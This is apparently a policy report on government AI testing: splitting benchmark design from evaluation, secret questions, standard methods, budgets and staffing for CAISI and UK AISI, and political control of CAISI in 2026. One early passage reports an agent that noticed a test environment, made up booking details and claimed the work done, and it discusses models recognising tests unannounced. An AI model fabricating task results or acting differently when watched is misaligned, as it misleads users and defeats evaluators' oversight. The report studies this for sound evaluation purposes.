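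Splitting the work makes saturation slower to fix. The evaluators are the first to see scores climbing, but they have to wait for the government to commission a harder test. That can take months, as it did for Britain's Zero Energy network. A government can delay saturation by including tasks that no current model can do, but it then pays for questions that provide no information until models improve.

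Models may also recognise when they are being tested. In the Singaporean and Korean exercise, an agent that couldn't open a flight-booking site wrote that it was in a "demo/test environment", invented the reservation details and added the flights to a calendar. Baek and colleagues saw such remarks rarely, and in only one of the 12 tasks. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, as NAAIMES warns, and researchers don't yet have a good way to measure this.

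Clues that a task is a test can come from the writer, who may invent an implausible company, or from the evaluator, whose software may give odd error messages. Some precautions against cheating may add more clues. NAAIMES advises evaluators to cut off internet access where a task doesn't need it, because models sometimes look up the answers, but an office computer with no internet is a little suspicious. If descriptions of a test end up in training data, later models may recognise its style even when every question is new. Replacing the questions would then help less than it does against ordinary contamination.

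### Private questions and a public purpose

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content secret so that developers can't train on it, and publishing its design so that outsiders can judge whether the test deserves attention. They define the content as the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer is correct and the method for combining the answers into a score. The design is the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure, together with the evidence that the score reflects that ability.

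Their model is the SAT, whose owner keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST similarly hides the images in its long-running face recognition tests and publishes its reports. HELM, a Stanford benchmark, publishes nearly everything, so anyone can check the results, but any developer can also train on the questions. Scale AI hides the questions for its SEAL leaderboards and reveals much less of the design.

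Economic theory gives some support for secrecy. Truong and colleagues cite a model in which a worker who doesn't know how much each part of the job counts towards a bonus has to put effort into all of them. Secrecy could work similarly for AI tests, because a developer that knew a safety score depended mostly on questions about synthesis could train its model to refuse those and neglect questions about purification.

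This division is attractive for a government that wants to set benchmarks. Officials could publish what the test measures and why, and answer for it politically, while a small group of writers and evaluators kept the questions secret. But neither category, as defined, includes the number of attempts, the tools or the computing budget, which can change a score more than replacing half the questions would. These details should be public too, because readers need them to interpret the score and a developer gains little from knowing, for example, that its model will get five attempts.

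Truong and colleagues would also hide scoring thresholds, which makes much more sense for a leaderboard than for a law. A regulator could hardly punish a developer for crossing a threshold it refused to disclose, so a government would probably have to publish the pass mark and how it calculates the total score, and keep only the questions secret.

Keeping questions secret also isn't enough if developers can choose which results count. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, users constantly supply new questions. But Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the strongest version's score. Somebody has to set rules on how many versions a developer may submit and which scores become public, and evaluators who depend on developers for business are poorly placed to enforce those rules.

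Hidden questions also need constant replacement. Wohnig and colleagues suggest retiring a fixed share after each round and publishing the retired questions for inspection. Before each round, the test's owners would also publish a hash of the questions, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file it was computed from. Outsiders could later confirm that nobody had swapped the questions to help a favoured model.

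Replacing questions can change a model's score even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose the government replaces 50 of its 200 questions, and each model scores an average of 10 points lower on the new questions than on the ones they replaced. Every model's overall score falls by 2.5 points, and one that was just over the pass mark now fails. The writers therefore have to test new questions against old ones and adjust the scores, which they can't do without running models. A government that commissions a benchmark has to keep paying for this work, and the writers need evaluators' data for as long as the benchmark is in use.

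### Standardising the method as well as the questions

A government can also write down the method for running a test. It could specify the attempts, tools and budget allowed, supply the software, and require every evaluator to report results in the same way.

Scoring should clearly be standardised. NAAIMES advises evaluators always to use the same criteria and graders when they compare models, since otherwise the results may reflect differences in grading. It is more cautious about standardising how evaluators get answers out of a model. Identical prompts suit a test of how well a particular prompt works, but a prompt that suits a model badly shows little about what that model could do. A government can therefore standardise prompts to rank models, but doing so may mislead it about the most dangerous thing each model can do.

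NIST's draft AI 200-2, released in August 2026, shows how far official standards have got. The draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method by which an organisation turns its own objectives into a set of tests. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that the purpose is to help organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. A hospital and a bank could both follow the method carefully and get results that nobody can compare. The framework may well help them choose software, but it doesn't give a government the common measurement that supporters of this reply need.

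NIST is separately drafting a testing standard that it hopes standards organisations will adopt. That draft also offers a general framework and leaves requirements and objectives to each organisation.

AI 800-2, CAISI's January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks, is much closer to what the reply requires. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, and NIST wrote it partly for outside evaluators. But it is voluntary, and NIST said when introducing it that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". A companion report, AI 800-3, deals with statistical error. Its statistical models, which NIST tried out on 22 language models and three benchmarks, measure uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods and estimate each question's difficulty. Those estimates could help a government replace retired questions with new ones of similar difficulty.

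Better reporting helps a great deal with some problems. If evaluators record the exact model version, settings, software and full logs, as NAAIMES recommends, a reader can see that one score came from a single attempt and another from five, but still can't work out what the first score would have been with five attempts. The network's members also haven't agreed on how flexible a report template should be or what evaluators should withhold, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

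Withholding matters most for dangerous tests. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute wants evaluators to be open about their aims and methods but to withhold sensitive datasets and what they learn about bypassing safeguards. That is sensible, but the bypass techniques are often the elicitation itself, so a second evaluator working from the published report would lack the part of the method that produced the score.

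A government could do better by standardising effort instead of prompts. It might give each evaluator 225 questions for tuning, 80 hours of staff time and a fixed computing budget. Each evaluator would then do a single run, with five attempts, on questions it hadn't seen. Evaluators could register this plan before they started and still fit their prompts to each model. Some would be better at fitting prompts than others, so the government should occasionally pay two of them to test the same model and publish the difference between their scores. A 65% pass mark would be fairly meaningful if the scores differed by 2 points, but if they differed by 20, the choice of evaluator could decide whether a model passed.

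### Which tests separate cleanly

NAAIMES wrote its guide for evaluators who run tests that other people have written. The guide mainly covers automated, question-based tests of what a model can do. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, studies of human uplift and tests of how models tend to behave, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents. This scope matches the experiments fairly well.

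| Kind of test | What the writer can hand over | What the evaluator still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with fixed answers, to rank models under standard settings | Everything, including the prompt and the software | Very little |
| Written answers that a second model grades | The questions, the rubric and the grading model | Whether the grades agree with those of human experts |
| Tasks for agents | The tasks and a working simulated environment | How the agent uses its tools, what budget it gets and which failures are really faults |
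| Human uplift studies | A detailed protocol | Whom to recruit and how to supervise them |
| Finding the most a model can do | The final questions and a limit on effort | The prompts, tools and extra training, which are most of the work |
| Attacks on safeguards | A goal and a rule for counting successes | The attack itself |

One team can write the first kind of test and another can run it, provided the government supplies the software and checks that different teams get the same score before it sets a pass mark. This works nearly as well for tests with graded written answers. It can probably work for tests of agents if the second team receives the complete environment along with the tasks, but the Singaporean and Korean results show that agreeing on the tasks and the criteria isn't enough. A second team can also run an uplift study, much as it could a medical trial, if it has the skill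 and money to recruit volunteers.

In the last two, writing the test is hard to separate from running it. A government can ask an evaluator to find out how much a model could help a poisoner, or to try to break the model's safeguards, but the evaluator invents most of the test while carrying it out. Officials who give this work to an independent evaluator are choosing a team more than a benchmark, and should expect to judge the team's skill and evidence as well as the score it reports.

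This is a problem for anyone who wants governments to set benchmarks mainly for safety. One organisation can hand a set of written questions like DualChem to another with modest losses. But a low score could mean either that the model is harmless or that nobody tried hard enough to draw out its abilities, and people who have worked on both the questions and the model are best able to tell which. For the gravest risks, a government therefore does better to have one team write and run the test, and to pay a second team to repeat the work independently.

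## What in-house government testing costs in money, staff and computing

A government that wants its own team to write and run tests for the most serious risks has to pay specialists, give them secure computers and keep replacing tests that have become too easy for models. Britain's experience is good evidence that governments can hire the right people, which some critics say is impossible at any price. Critics also say that in-house testing costs too much. Whether it does depends on how much testing a government wants and what it would pay somebody else to do it.

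### What the United States and Britain spend

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because they cover different things. For fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for its work on AI. Of this, "up to $10,000,000" was for CAISI, according to the congressional statement quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. A letter to Congress from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) gives the same amount.

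IFP puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, counting the $10 million Congress appropriated and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. The loan covered only fiscal years 2025 and 2026, which is probably why ABC News reported $10 million a year in November 2026.

The same confusion affects comparisons with Britain. ABC News says CAISI gets about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, but it uses a CAISI budget of $15 million. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80–90 million a year. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer, so it has up to twice as much money per employee to spend on computing, contractors and pay.

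Congress may give the American centre more money. For fiscal year 2027, the president requested $27 million according to IFP, or $28 million according to NIST budget slides (2026). The House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed up to $15 million, some of which would have to fund grants for AI chip security. It also proposed cutting NIST's main research account by $249 million, which would make it harder for NIST to top up the centre's budget from other funds.

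A separate bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. He admitted that nobody yet knows how much the centre needs, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

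### Where the money goes

Most of the money goes on staff. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. Benefits, buildings and other overheads bring the full cost to about $350,000 a year per person, or $29,000 a month. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million appropriation would pay for fewer than 30 people, with nothing left for computing.

Some kinds of evaluation take far more staff time than others. In early 2024, Stein and colleagues asked 11 experts from developers, regulators, universities and nonprofits how many people it would take to test one new model or major update. The experts also estimated what testers would need one to three years later if the risks proved critical. The table shows what those later estimates would cost at IFP's rate.

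| Work on one model | Expert time | Cost at $350,000 per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | 1–3 people for a week | $7,000–20,000 |
| Benchmarks with hand-written prompts | 2–5 people for a week | $13,000–34,000 |
| Attacks by experts on weapons and similar dangers | 10–100 people for a month | $290,000–2.9 million |
| Tests of a model's tendencies, or with extra tools to bring out its abilities | 10–100 people for a month | $290,000–2.9 million |
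| Studies of how people use the model | 10–100 people for a month | $290,000–2.9 million |
| Judging all the evidence | 3–20 people for a month | $90,000–580,000 |

These ranges are very wide, and the survey covered only 11 people. The experts thought that studies of how people use a model took fewer than five people for a month in 2024, which means they expected the work to at least double and perhaps to grow more than twentyfold. Better coding tools may have cut the engineering time since then. But the gap between the cheapest and most expensive rows is probably real. A government can run standard benchmarks on every important model for less than the cost of one employee, while a single thorough investigation of weapons risks could use up a quarter of CAISI's appropriation.

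Computing for each run can be cheap. At the median cost, UK AISI's twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on its Zero Energy network come to about $2,000. If five people worked full-time for the five months it took to build the network, their time cost about $730,000 at IFP's rate, more than 300 times as much as the runs.

Reading the results can cost more than producing them. IFP notes that evaluators must search hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning, and two weeks of one specialist's time costs over $13,000, several times as much as those twelve runs.

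Computing is most expensive when a government hosts its own copy of the model. Testers need that copy to retrain the model or study its internals without relying on the developer's machines. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that this requires only 128 to 512 advanced chips. Meta used 16,000 to train Llama 3.1 405B. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, running 128 to 512 chips all year would cost $3.4–13.5 million.

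Security adds much more to the cost. FAS wants an "air-gapped" facility (one with no connection to outside networks) that could withstand attacks by foreign governments. It cites researchers who think neither existing data centres nor AI developers could withstand such attacks. The developers' vulnerability somewhat weakens the case for the facility, because a foreign government could steal a model from its developer instead. But a government facility might hold several developers' models along with secret information about nuclear weapons, so it would be a more attractive target than any one developer.

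A cheaper option is to send government testers to the developer's premises. This works well for ordinary questions, but not for tests built on classified information, because the developer could see them.

Tests also need upkeep, and the hardest ones seem likely to need it sooner than IFP expects, given how quickly models beat Zero Energy. IFP thinks most of CAISI's early technical work will go into building tests, and that staff can then move on to running them because the tests can "run for many years before needing major updates". If a government kept ten tests as elaborate as Zero Energy and replaced each one every two years, at $730,000 each, it would spend about $3.7 million a year just to maintain that number. A body with $84 million could afford this, but it would take more than a third of a $10 million budget.

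### What the larger budgets would buy

IFP and FAS both want a much larger American testing centre. IFP costed the tasks the Trump administration had given CAISI, after talking to evaluation organisations and comparing its staffing estimates with those of bodies such as UK AISI. It describes a "limited" and an "equipped" version of the centre, while FAS calls its proposal "CAISI+".

| Budget | Cost per year | What it would buy |
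|---|---|---|
| IFP's limited version | $26 million | Core tests of new American and foreign models for weapons, hacking and hidden backdoors; baseline standards |
| IFP's equipped version | $84 million | A wider set of tests, run more often; joint work with intelligence agencies; a large role in international standards |
| FAS's CAISI+ | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | 80–150 technical staff; a secure computing facility; safety research; emergency advice to the president |

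IFP adds 8% to staff and overhead costs for computing and 10% for contracts and grants. If the total is $84 million, about $71 million would go to staff and overhead, enough for roughly 200 employees, with $5.7 million for computing and $7.1 million for contracts and grants. The limited version would pay for about 60 employees.

The $84 million covers more than testing, so a government that wanted only a testing body could spend less. Of the $52 million that IFP assigns to particular tasks, $24.6 million goes to developing tests and standards and $13.7 million to running tests and monitoring the industry. Another $10.2 million pays for sharing findings, international standards and work with companies, and $3.5 million pays for bringing in AI researchers.

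The two estimates are closer than they look, because FAS's range for annual costs includes IFP's figure. The main difference is the secure facility, for which IFP sets aside no separate construction money. A centre with IFP's budget could do plenty of black-box testing and retrain models that anyone can download. It would need to borrow a secure site to hold the most valuable private models, perhaps one of the Department of Energy laboratories that FAS suggests using in the meantime.

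IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on AI testing as a share of the government budget. That comparison is a poor argument for spending more, because testing a model costs about the same whichever government does it, and a country with a larger budget doesn't need proportionally more testing. The $80–90 million that Britain spends is a better guide to what a competent testing body costs.

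### Estimating staff from other industries

Stein and colleagues used a different method to estimate how many people a government would need. For each industry in their study, they counted the public employees who collect and judge audit evidence and divided that number by the industry's revenue. They multiplied the result by $25 billion, their 2024 figure for the size of the American advanced AI industry.

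American aviation, for example, had 1,822 such employees and revenue of about $63 billion, or 28.92 employees per billion dollars. Multiplying by 25 gives 723, which they report as 600–900. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for an AI industry four times as large.

| Industry | Public auditing staff | Staff for a $25 billion AI industry | Staff for a $100 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
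| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | 1,250–2,000 | 5,000–8,000 |
| Civil aircraft | 1,822 | 600–900 | 2,400–3,600 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 11 | 250–400 | 1,000–1,600 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 100–200 | 400–800 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a country like the United States will need hundreds of government auditors if AI remains as risky and concentrated as these industries. At IFP's rate, 600–900 people would cost $210–315 million a year, and 2,400–3,600 would cost $840 million to $1.26 billion.

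The larger figures aren't credible, because revenue is a poor guide to how much testing AI needs. If a developer sells the same model to four times as many customers, its revenue may quadruple, but testers still have only one model to examine. A company that gives its model away may earn nothing from a model that needs a lot of testing, as CAISI's work on downloadable Chinese models shows. Stein and colleagues concede in a footnote that the industry's size doesn't necessarily match the demand for audits, and call their estimate simplistic.

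Aviation also needs inspectors for reasons that don't apply to AI. About 1,370 of the 1,822 employees work in the division that oversees airlines, pilots and mechanics, and their work grows with the amount of flying. Aircraft of the same design can also wear out differently, unlike copies of an AI model, which are identical. The other 452 employees check how companies design and build aircraft, which is closer to testing a model. Counting only those 452 gives an estimate of about 180 people for a $25 billion AI industry, instead of 723.

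The nuclear estimate is worse. Stein and colleagues scale the 36 employees up to 1,250 or more because they divide by what American nuclear plants spend on cybersecurity rather than by the plants' revenue. They put that spending at $0.36 billion, which would give 100 employees per billion dollars, but they list 66.67.

They left out the people who develop audits because they lacked data, and this omission has the opposite effect. It might not matter much in an industry with settled methods, but IFP would spend nearly twice as much on developing AI tests and standards as on running tests.

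The number of models is a better starting point for estimating staff. Suppose six developers each release two major models a year, and a government does all the work in the experts' estimates for every one. Four kinds of test (attacks by experts, tests of a model's tendencies and abilities, studies of users and assessments of wider effects on society) take 10–100 person-months each. Judging the evidence takes another 3–20 and managing the project 2–5. The total is 45–425 person-months per model, so testing twelve models a year would take 45–425 full-time staff.

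At IFP's rate they would cost $16–149 million a year. The true range is narrower, because the four kinds of test are unlikely to all take the least or the most time at once. The estimate is still rough, but it reflects testers' workload, rising when developers release more models or officials find a new danger to test for. It suggests that IFP's 200 people could test the leading models properly, while the 30 or so that CAISI's appropriation would pay for could not.

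### Hiring, turnover and delay

Even with a budget for 200 specialists, the government would find senior researchers harder to hire than ordinary engineers. In the 2024 salary surveys that Stein and colleagues used, an ordinary deep-learning engineer earned $150,000–182,000, which is within the federal pay limit. IFP says CAISI would have to use special pay scales, which go above that limit, for scientists and senior staff. Obernolte's bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He offered an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew that too, because the right number wasn't clear.

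Some researchers will accept less money to work on a problem they care about, particularly if the job gives them access to unreleased models. CAISI hired Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. Transformer reports that the centre's technical staff are widely regarded as among the strongest in Washington.

Special
 staff can also be hard to keep. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and his predecessor had lasted only days. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to a report in The Information cited by Reuters (2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). If an organisation with 30 specialists loses three, it loses a tenth of its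 expertise and possibly the only person who knows how to run a particular test.

Money often arrives late as well. Congress passed the budget for fiscal year 2026 in January, more than three months after the year began. A manager who doesn't know next year's budget will hesitate to offer anyone a permanent job. The government can borrow people from universities or other agencies, but IFP considers this a stopgap that wouldn't be enough even for its limited version.

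Secure buildings take even longer. Under FAS's timetable, planning and procurement for the facility start immediately, but construction doesn't begin for 12 to 18 months. Developers would release several more generations of models before it opened, so the only way to do this kind of testing soon is to rent computers or use existing government sites.

UK AISI shows that a government can overcome most of these problems. It started with £100 million, according to FAS, and built a large team within a few years. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety report for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some too and reported them privately. UK AISI's findings show that government staff can find problems in some of the world's most advanced models, even though American companies built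 them and UK AISI has no power to demand access.

Britain's success is also partly due to politics. UK AISI's chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, became its interim director. An institute whose leaders have influence in government can probably recruit more easily than one that officials ignore. The British example shows that governments can build this capacity, but a government that copied only the budget might get a weaker institute.

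### Whether contractors cost less

Outsourcing can save money because a contractor with many clients can build a test once and charge each of them part of the cost. The contractor can also move its staff to other work when no developer is releasing a model, while a government has to pay its own staff all year. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of approved outside experts for busy periods, with contracts agreed in advance so that officials can call on them quickly.

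Staff counts from other industries can understate how many people it takes to supervise private auditors. Stein and colleagues count only eight public employees who oversee the testing of radio devices in the United States, and only two for company accounts. The first number is plausible because the tests are standard. The second is misleading because those two employees handle appointments and budgets for a separate board that inspects accounting firms, and the count leaves out the hundreds of people who work for that board.

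A contract for advanced AI testing needs more supervision than one for testing radios. Suppose a government needs 30 people to do a year's testing, which would cost $10.5 million in-house at IFP's rate. It hires a contractor that adds 10% for profit, and keeps six specialists of its own, at $2.1 million, to specify the work, read the logs and repeat some of the tests. If the contractor's costs before profit are the same as the government's, outsourcing costs $13.65 million, or 30% more than testing in-house. For outsourcing to break even, the contractor's costs would have to be about 27% lower than the government's.

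A private evaluator might manage that for a standard benchmark it already runs for other clients, but it would struggle with a secret test that has only one customer. This is particularly true because private evaluators attract specialists partly by paying more than governments do.

The government could save money by employing two supervisors instead of six, but it would then rely on the contractor to judge its own work, and a missed danger could cost far more than four salaries. Supervisors also need to run tests regularly to maintain their skills, so a government that outsources all its testing will find it hard to keep good supervisors.

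Secure facilities can make outsourcing much more expensive. If half of FAS's set-up cost is for the secure site, one site costs $78–138 million. Two contractors that each built one would together spend twice that and recover the money through their fees. The government could avoid this by letting both work in its own facility, but then it would have paid for one of the most expensive parts of in-house testing.

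The EU's contracts cost €9.08 million, less than IFP's equipped CAISI would spend in two months, but that price understates the full cost of outsourcing. The contractors bring tests that other people have already paid for, such as SecureBio's virology questions, and the AI Office still needs its own staff to use the results. If every government bought its tests this way, somebody would still have to pay to develop new ones.

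Considering cost therefore leads to much the same division of work that Stein and colleagues recommend on grounds of risk. Contractors can spread the expense of standard black-box tests across many clients, but the government would be the only customer for secret tests and would have to pay for the secure building whether or not it hired a contractor. IFP's budget roughly follows this pattern, with little staff time for tests of general ability, which IFP thinks companies already do well, and 10% of its base for outside specialists and grants.

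## Political control over what is tested and published

Staff at a government testing centre don't need developers' fees, but they work for politicians, who can replace their director, stop them publishing and ignore their findings. The Trump administration seems to have done all three to CAISI in 2026. But nobody has reported that officials changed a score, and that affects which safeguards are worth having.

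### What happened to CAISI

In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, and replaced him within days. A department official thanked Burns and said the department had changed its plans, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. But the Washington Post reported, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. CAISI's head of AI safety used to work for OpenAI, so the administration wasn't applying a general rule that keeps a developer's former employees from judging its models, though such a rule could be a reasonable precaution.

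Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. A Commerce official said his appointment was always meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST's director took over as acting head, and in November the centre still had no permanent head.

Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that by 11 May the Commerce Department had removed CAISI's six-day-old announcement of new testing agreements from its website. The department gave no explanation. The deletion kept very little secret because the news had already spread, and CAISI carried on testing, according to Transformer.

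On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the classified benchmark of hacking ability. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

CAISI still published some work after the pause began. It released assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and later one of a third, GLM-5.3. NIST also lists new guidance from the centre, including a draft on uplift studies. The Kimi K3 report includes American models' scores without labelling which model got which. Americans could therefore read their government's view of Chinese models, but not of the American models that most of them use. CAISI had published little about American models before June either.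 The latest report of a pre-release test on NIST's list dates from when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute, so it is hard to say how many reports the order stopped.

In early August the White House said it had finished a framework for testing models before their release. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the framework should explain how developers find out whether a model is covered, how the government will protect models it receives up to 30 days before release, and which "trusted partners" also get early access. Three developers commented on a draft, but the White House decided to show the final version only to participating companies, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported. Large developers therefore helped shape rules that their smaller competitors, their customers and America's allies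 can't read.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued several agencies to get it (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The lawsuit quickly produced 132 pages of records, but they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The administration then declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

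The White House was also taking over more of CAISI's management. In October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the centre. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the plan to move three of the centre's senior staff.

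In November the Associated Press cited two former officials who said the centre's staff had been reporting informally to a White House office. Critics quoted by ABC News feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen. An informal arrangement is particularly hard to check because no public rule limits what the White House may ask the staff to change.

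CAISI's findings also seem to have had little influence on the government's biggest decisions about American models. In 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. One of them, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

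Politicians are entitled to make such decisions, since test results can't determine how much risk to accept. But outsiders can't tell whether politicians followed the evidence unless the assessment is published.

### How much secrecy national security justifies

The administration has a serious argument for keeping some of this secret. A detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help a hostile government choose which model to steal or which attacks to try. The administration finished the framework days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026) acknowledges that the secrecy may be partly unavoidable. It also notes that the order creates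 no compulsory licensing, so companies aren't legally bound by the secret framework.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, accepted much of this argument when he wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 30 June. In the letter, reproduced in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he praised the expertise of the National Security Agency (NSA) and warned that adversaries could steal American technology. He nevertheless asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. His case rests on competition with China more than on holding the government to account, but it shows that people who share the administration's aims can still want CAISI to resume publishing.

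The case for secrecy is much better for some kinds of information than for others.

| Information | Reason to keep it secret | Strength of the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and attack methods | Developers could train on the questions, and criminals could copy the methods | Strong |
| Scores of unreleased models | They show thieves what is worth stealing and reveal commercial plans | Strong until release, then weaker |
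| The threshold for a "covered" model | A developer could aim just below it | Moderate |
| How the government chooses trusted partners | Applicants could tailor their applications | Weak |

Britain's practice makes it harder to justify withholding all scores. Its AI Security Institute has publicly said that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 are two of the biggest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. So a close ally of the United States considers it safe to disclose which American models are becoming dangerous. The NSA's benchmark may use more sensitive material, but CAISI's own evaluations are unclassified.

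CAISI's mandate suggests that it also has a reason to protect American developers, even though it takes no fees from them. According to NIST, the centre's duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Foreign regulators could use a damaging report on an American model to justify such regulation.

### What it means for each arrangement

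These events weaken the case for government testing, particularly the claim that government testers are more independent than private ones. They have little effect on its other advantages, such as access to secret intelligence.

A government that only sets the benchmark is exposed to the same pressure, because whoever controls the testers may also control the choice of test. Under the June order, the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop the hacking benchmark, and the NSA's director then decides which models meet the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both helps set the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

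Its remedy is to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres have secure buildings and don't depend on developers for funding. They would probably catch technical errors. But they would be poorly placed to resist political pressure, because they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA.

Licensing private evaluators spreads the power more widely, since officials would have to pressure several organisations to suppress a finding. But the federal draft described earlier would let CAISI's director reject any element of an evaluator's plan, and the administration replaced that director within days in April. If an evaluator embarrassed the White House, the director might reject its next plan. Evaluators that need no licence are safer from this. Irregular published its results on GPT-6 Astra while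 CAISI was keeping quiet about American models, although Irregular presumably needed OpenAI's cooperation.

### The order on "woke AI"

Political influence on the choice of tests is easiest to see where people disagree about the right answers. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Its main example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion.

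Supporters can argue that any buyer may specify what it buys. They can add that a civil servant who asks a model for facts shouldn't get answers its developer has slanted, and that the order leaves companies free to sell whatever they like to everybody else. Critics reply that an order isn't neutral if it names one side's doctrine as its example of bias. Developers also tend to build one model for all their customers, so a rule for federal purchases could change the answers everyone gets.

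If the order were turned into a benchmark, the choice of questions could determine the result. Suppose a model leans left on 20 of 100 questions about diversity and right on 20 of 100 questions about policing. A test with only the diversity questions would show a left-wing bias, one with only the policing questions would show a right-wing bias, and one with both would show no overall lean. An independent evaluator running the test wouldn't correct a slanted choice of questions. It would help more to have people from opposing parties agree on the questions, and to publish them after use.

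Safety tests are less vulnerable, because nearly everyone agrees that a model shouldn't help make nerve gas. But politicians still decide which dangers deserve a test. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained in an August 2026 letter to Lutnick that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing such results. Khanna opposes the administration and relied on press reports, but CAISI's published key findings on GLM-5.2, which cover the model's abilities and safeguards but not propaganda, are consistent with his complaint. If he is right, CAISI stopped publishing the results within about a year of the White House requesting the tests.

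### Whether legal safeguards would help

The Commerce secretary gave CAISI its present form, and no statute sets out its duties. The AI Security and Innovation Act, the bill behind the proposed $20 million budget, would write them into law. Transformer argues that this would help insulate the centre from political influence. It would make the centre harder to abolish, but a law that only listed its duties wouldn't have saved Burns's job or kept the centre publishing reports.

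Appointing outside advisers for fixed terms protects them only if the president can't dismiss them early. The National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, has 24 members, all scientists whom the president appoints for six years, according to AIP, a federation of physics societies. Times Higher Education's *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull* (2026) reported that the White House dismissed all the board's members on a Friday in April 2026 and gave no reason until the following Monday.

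The courts may not let Congress add that protection. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that two Supreme Court rulings will greatly erode neutral technical oversight by independent agencies. The first, *Loper Bright* (2024), ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The second, *Slaughter*, arose from the president's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

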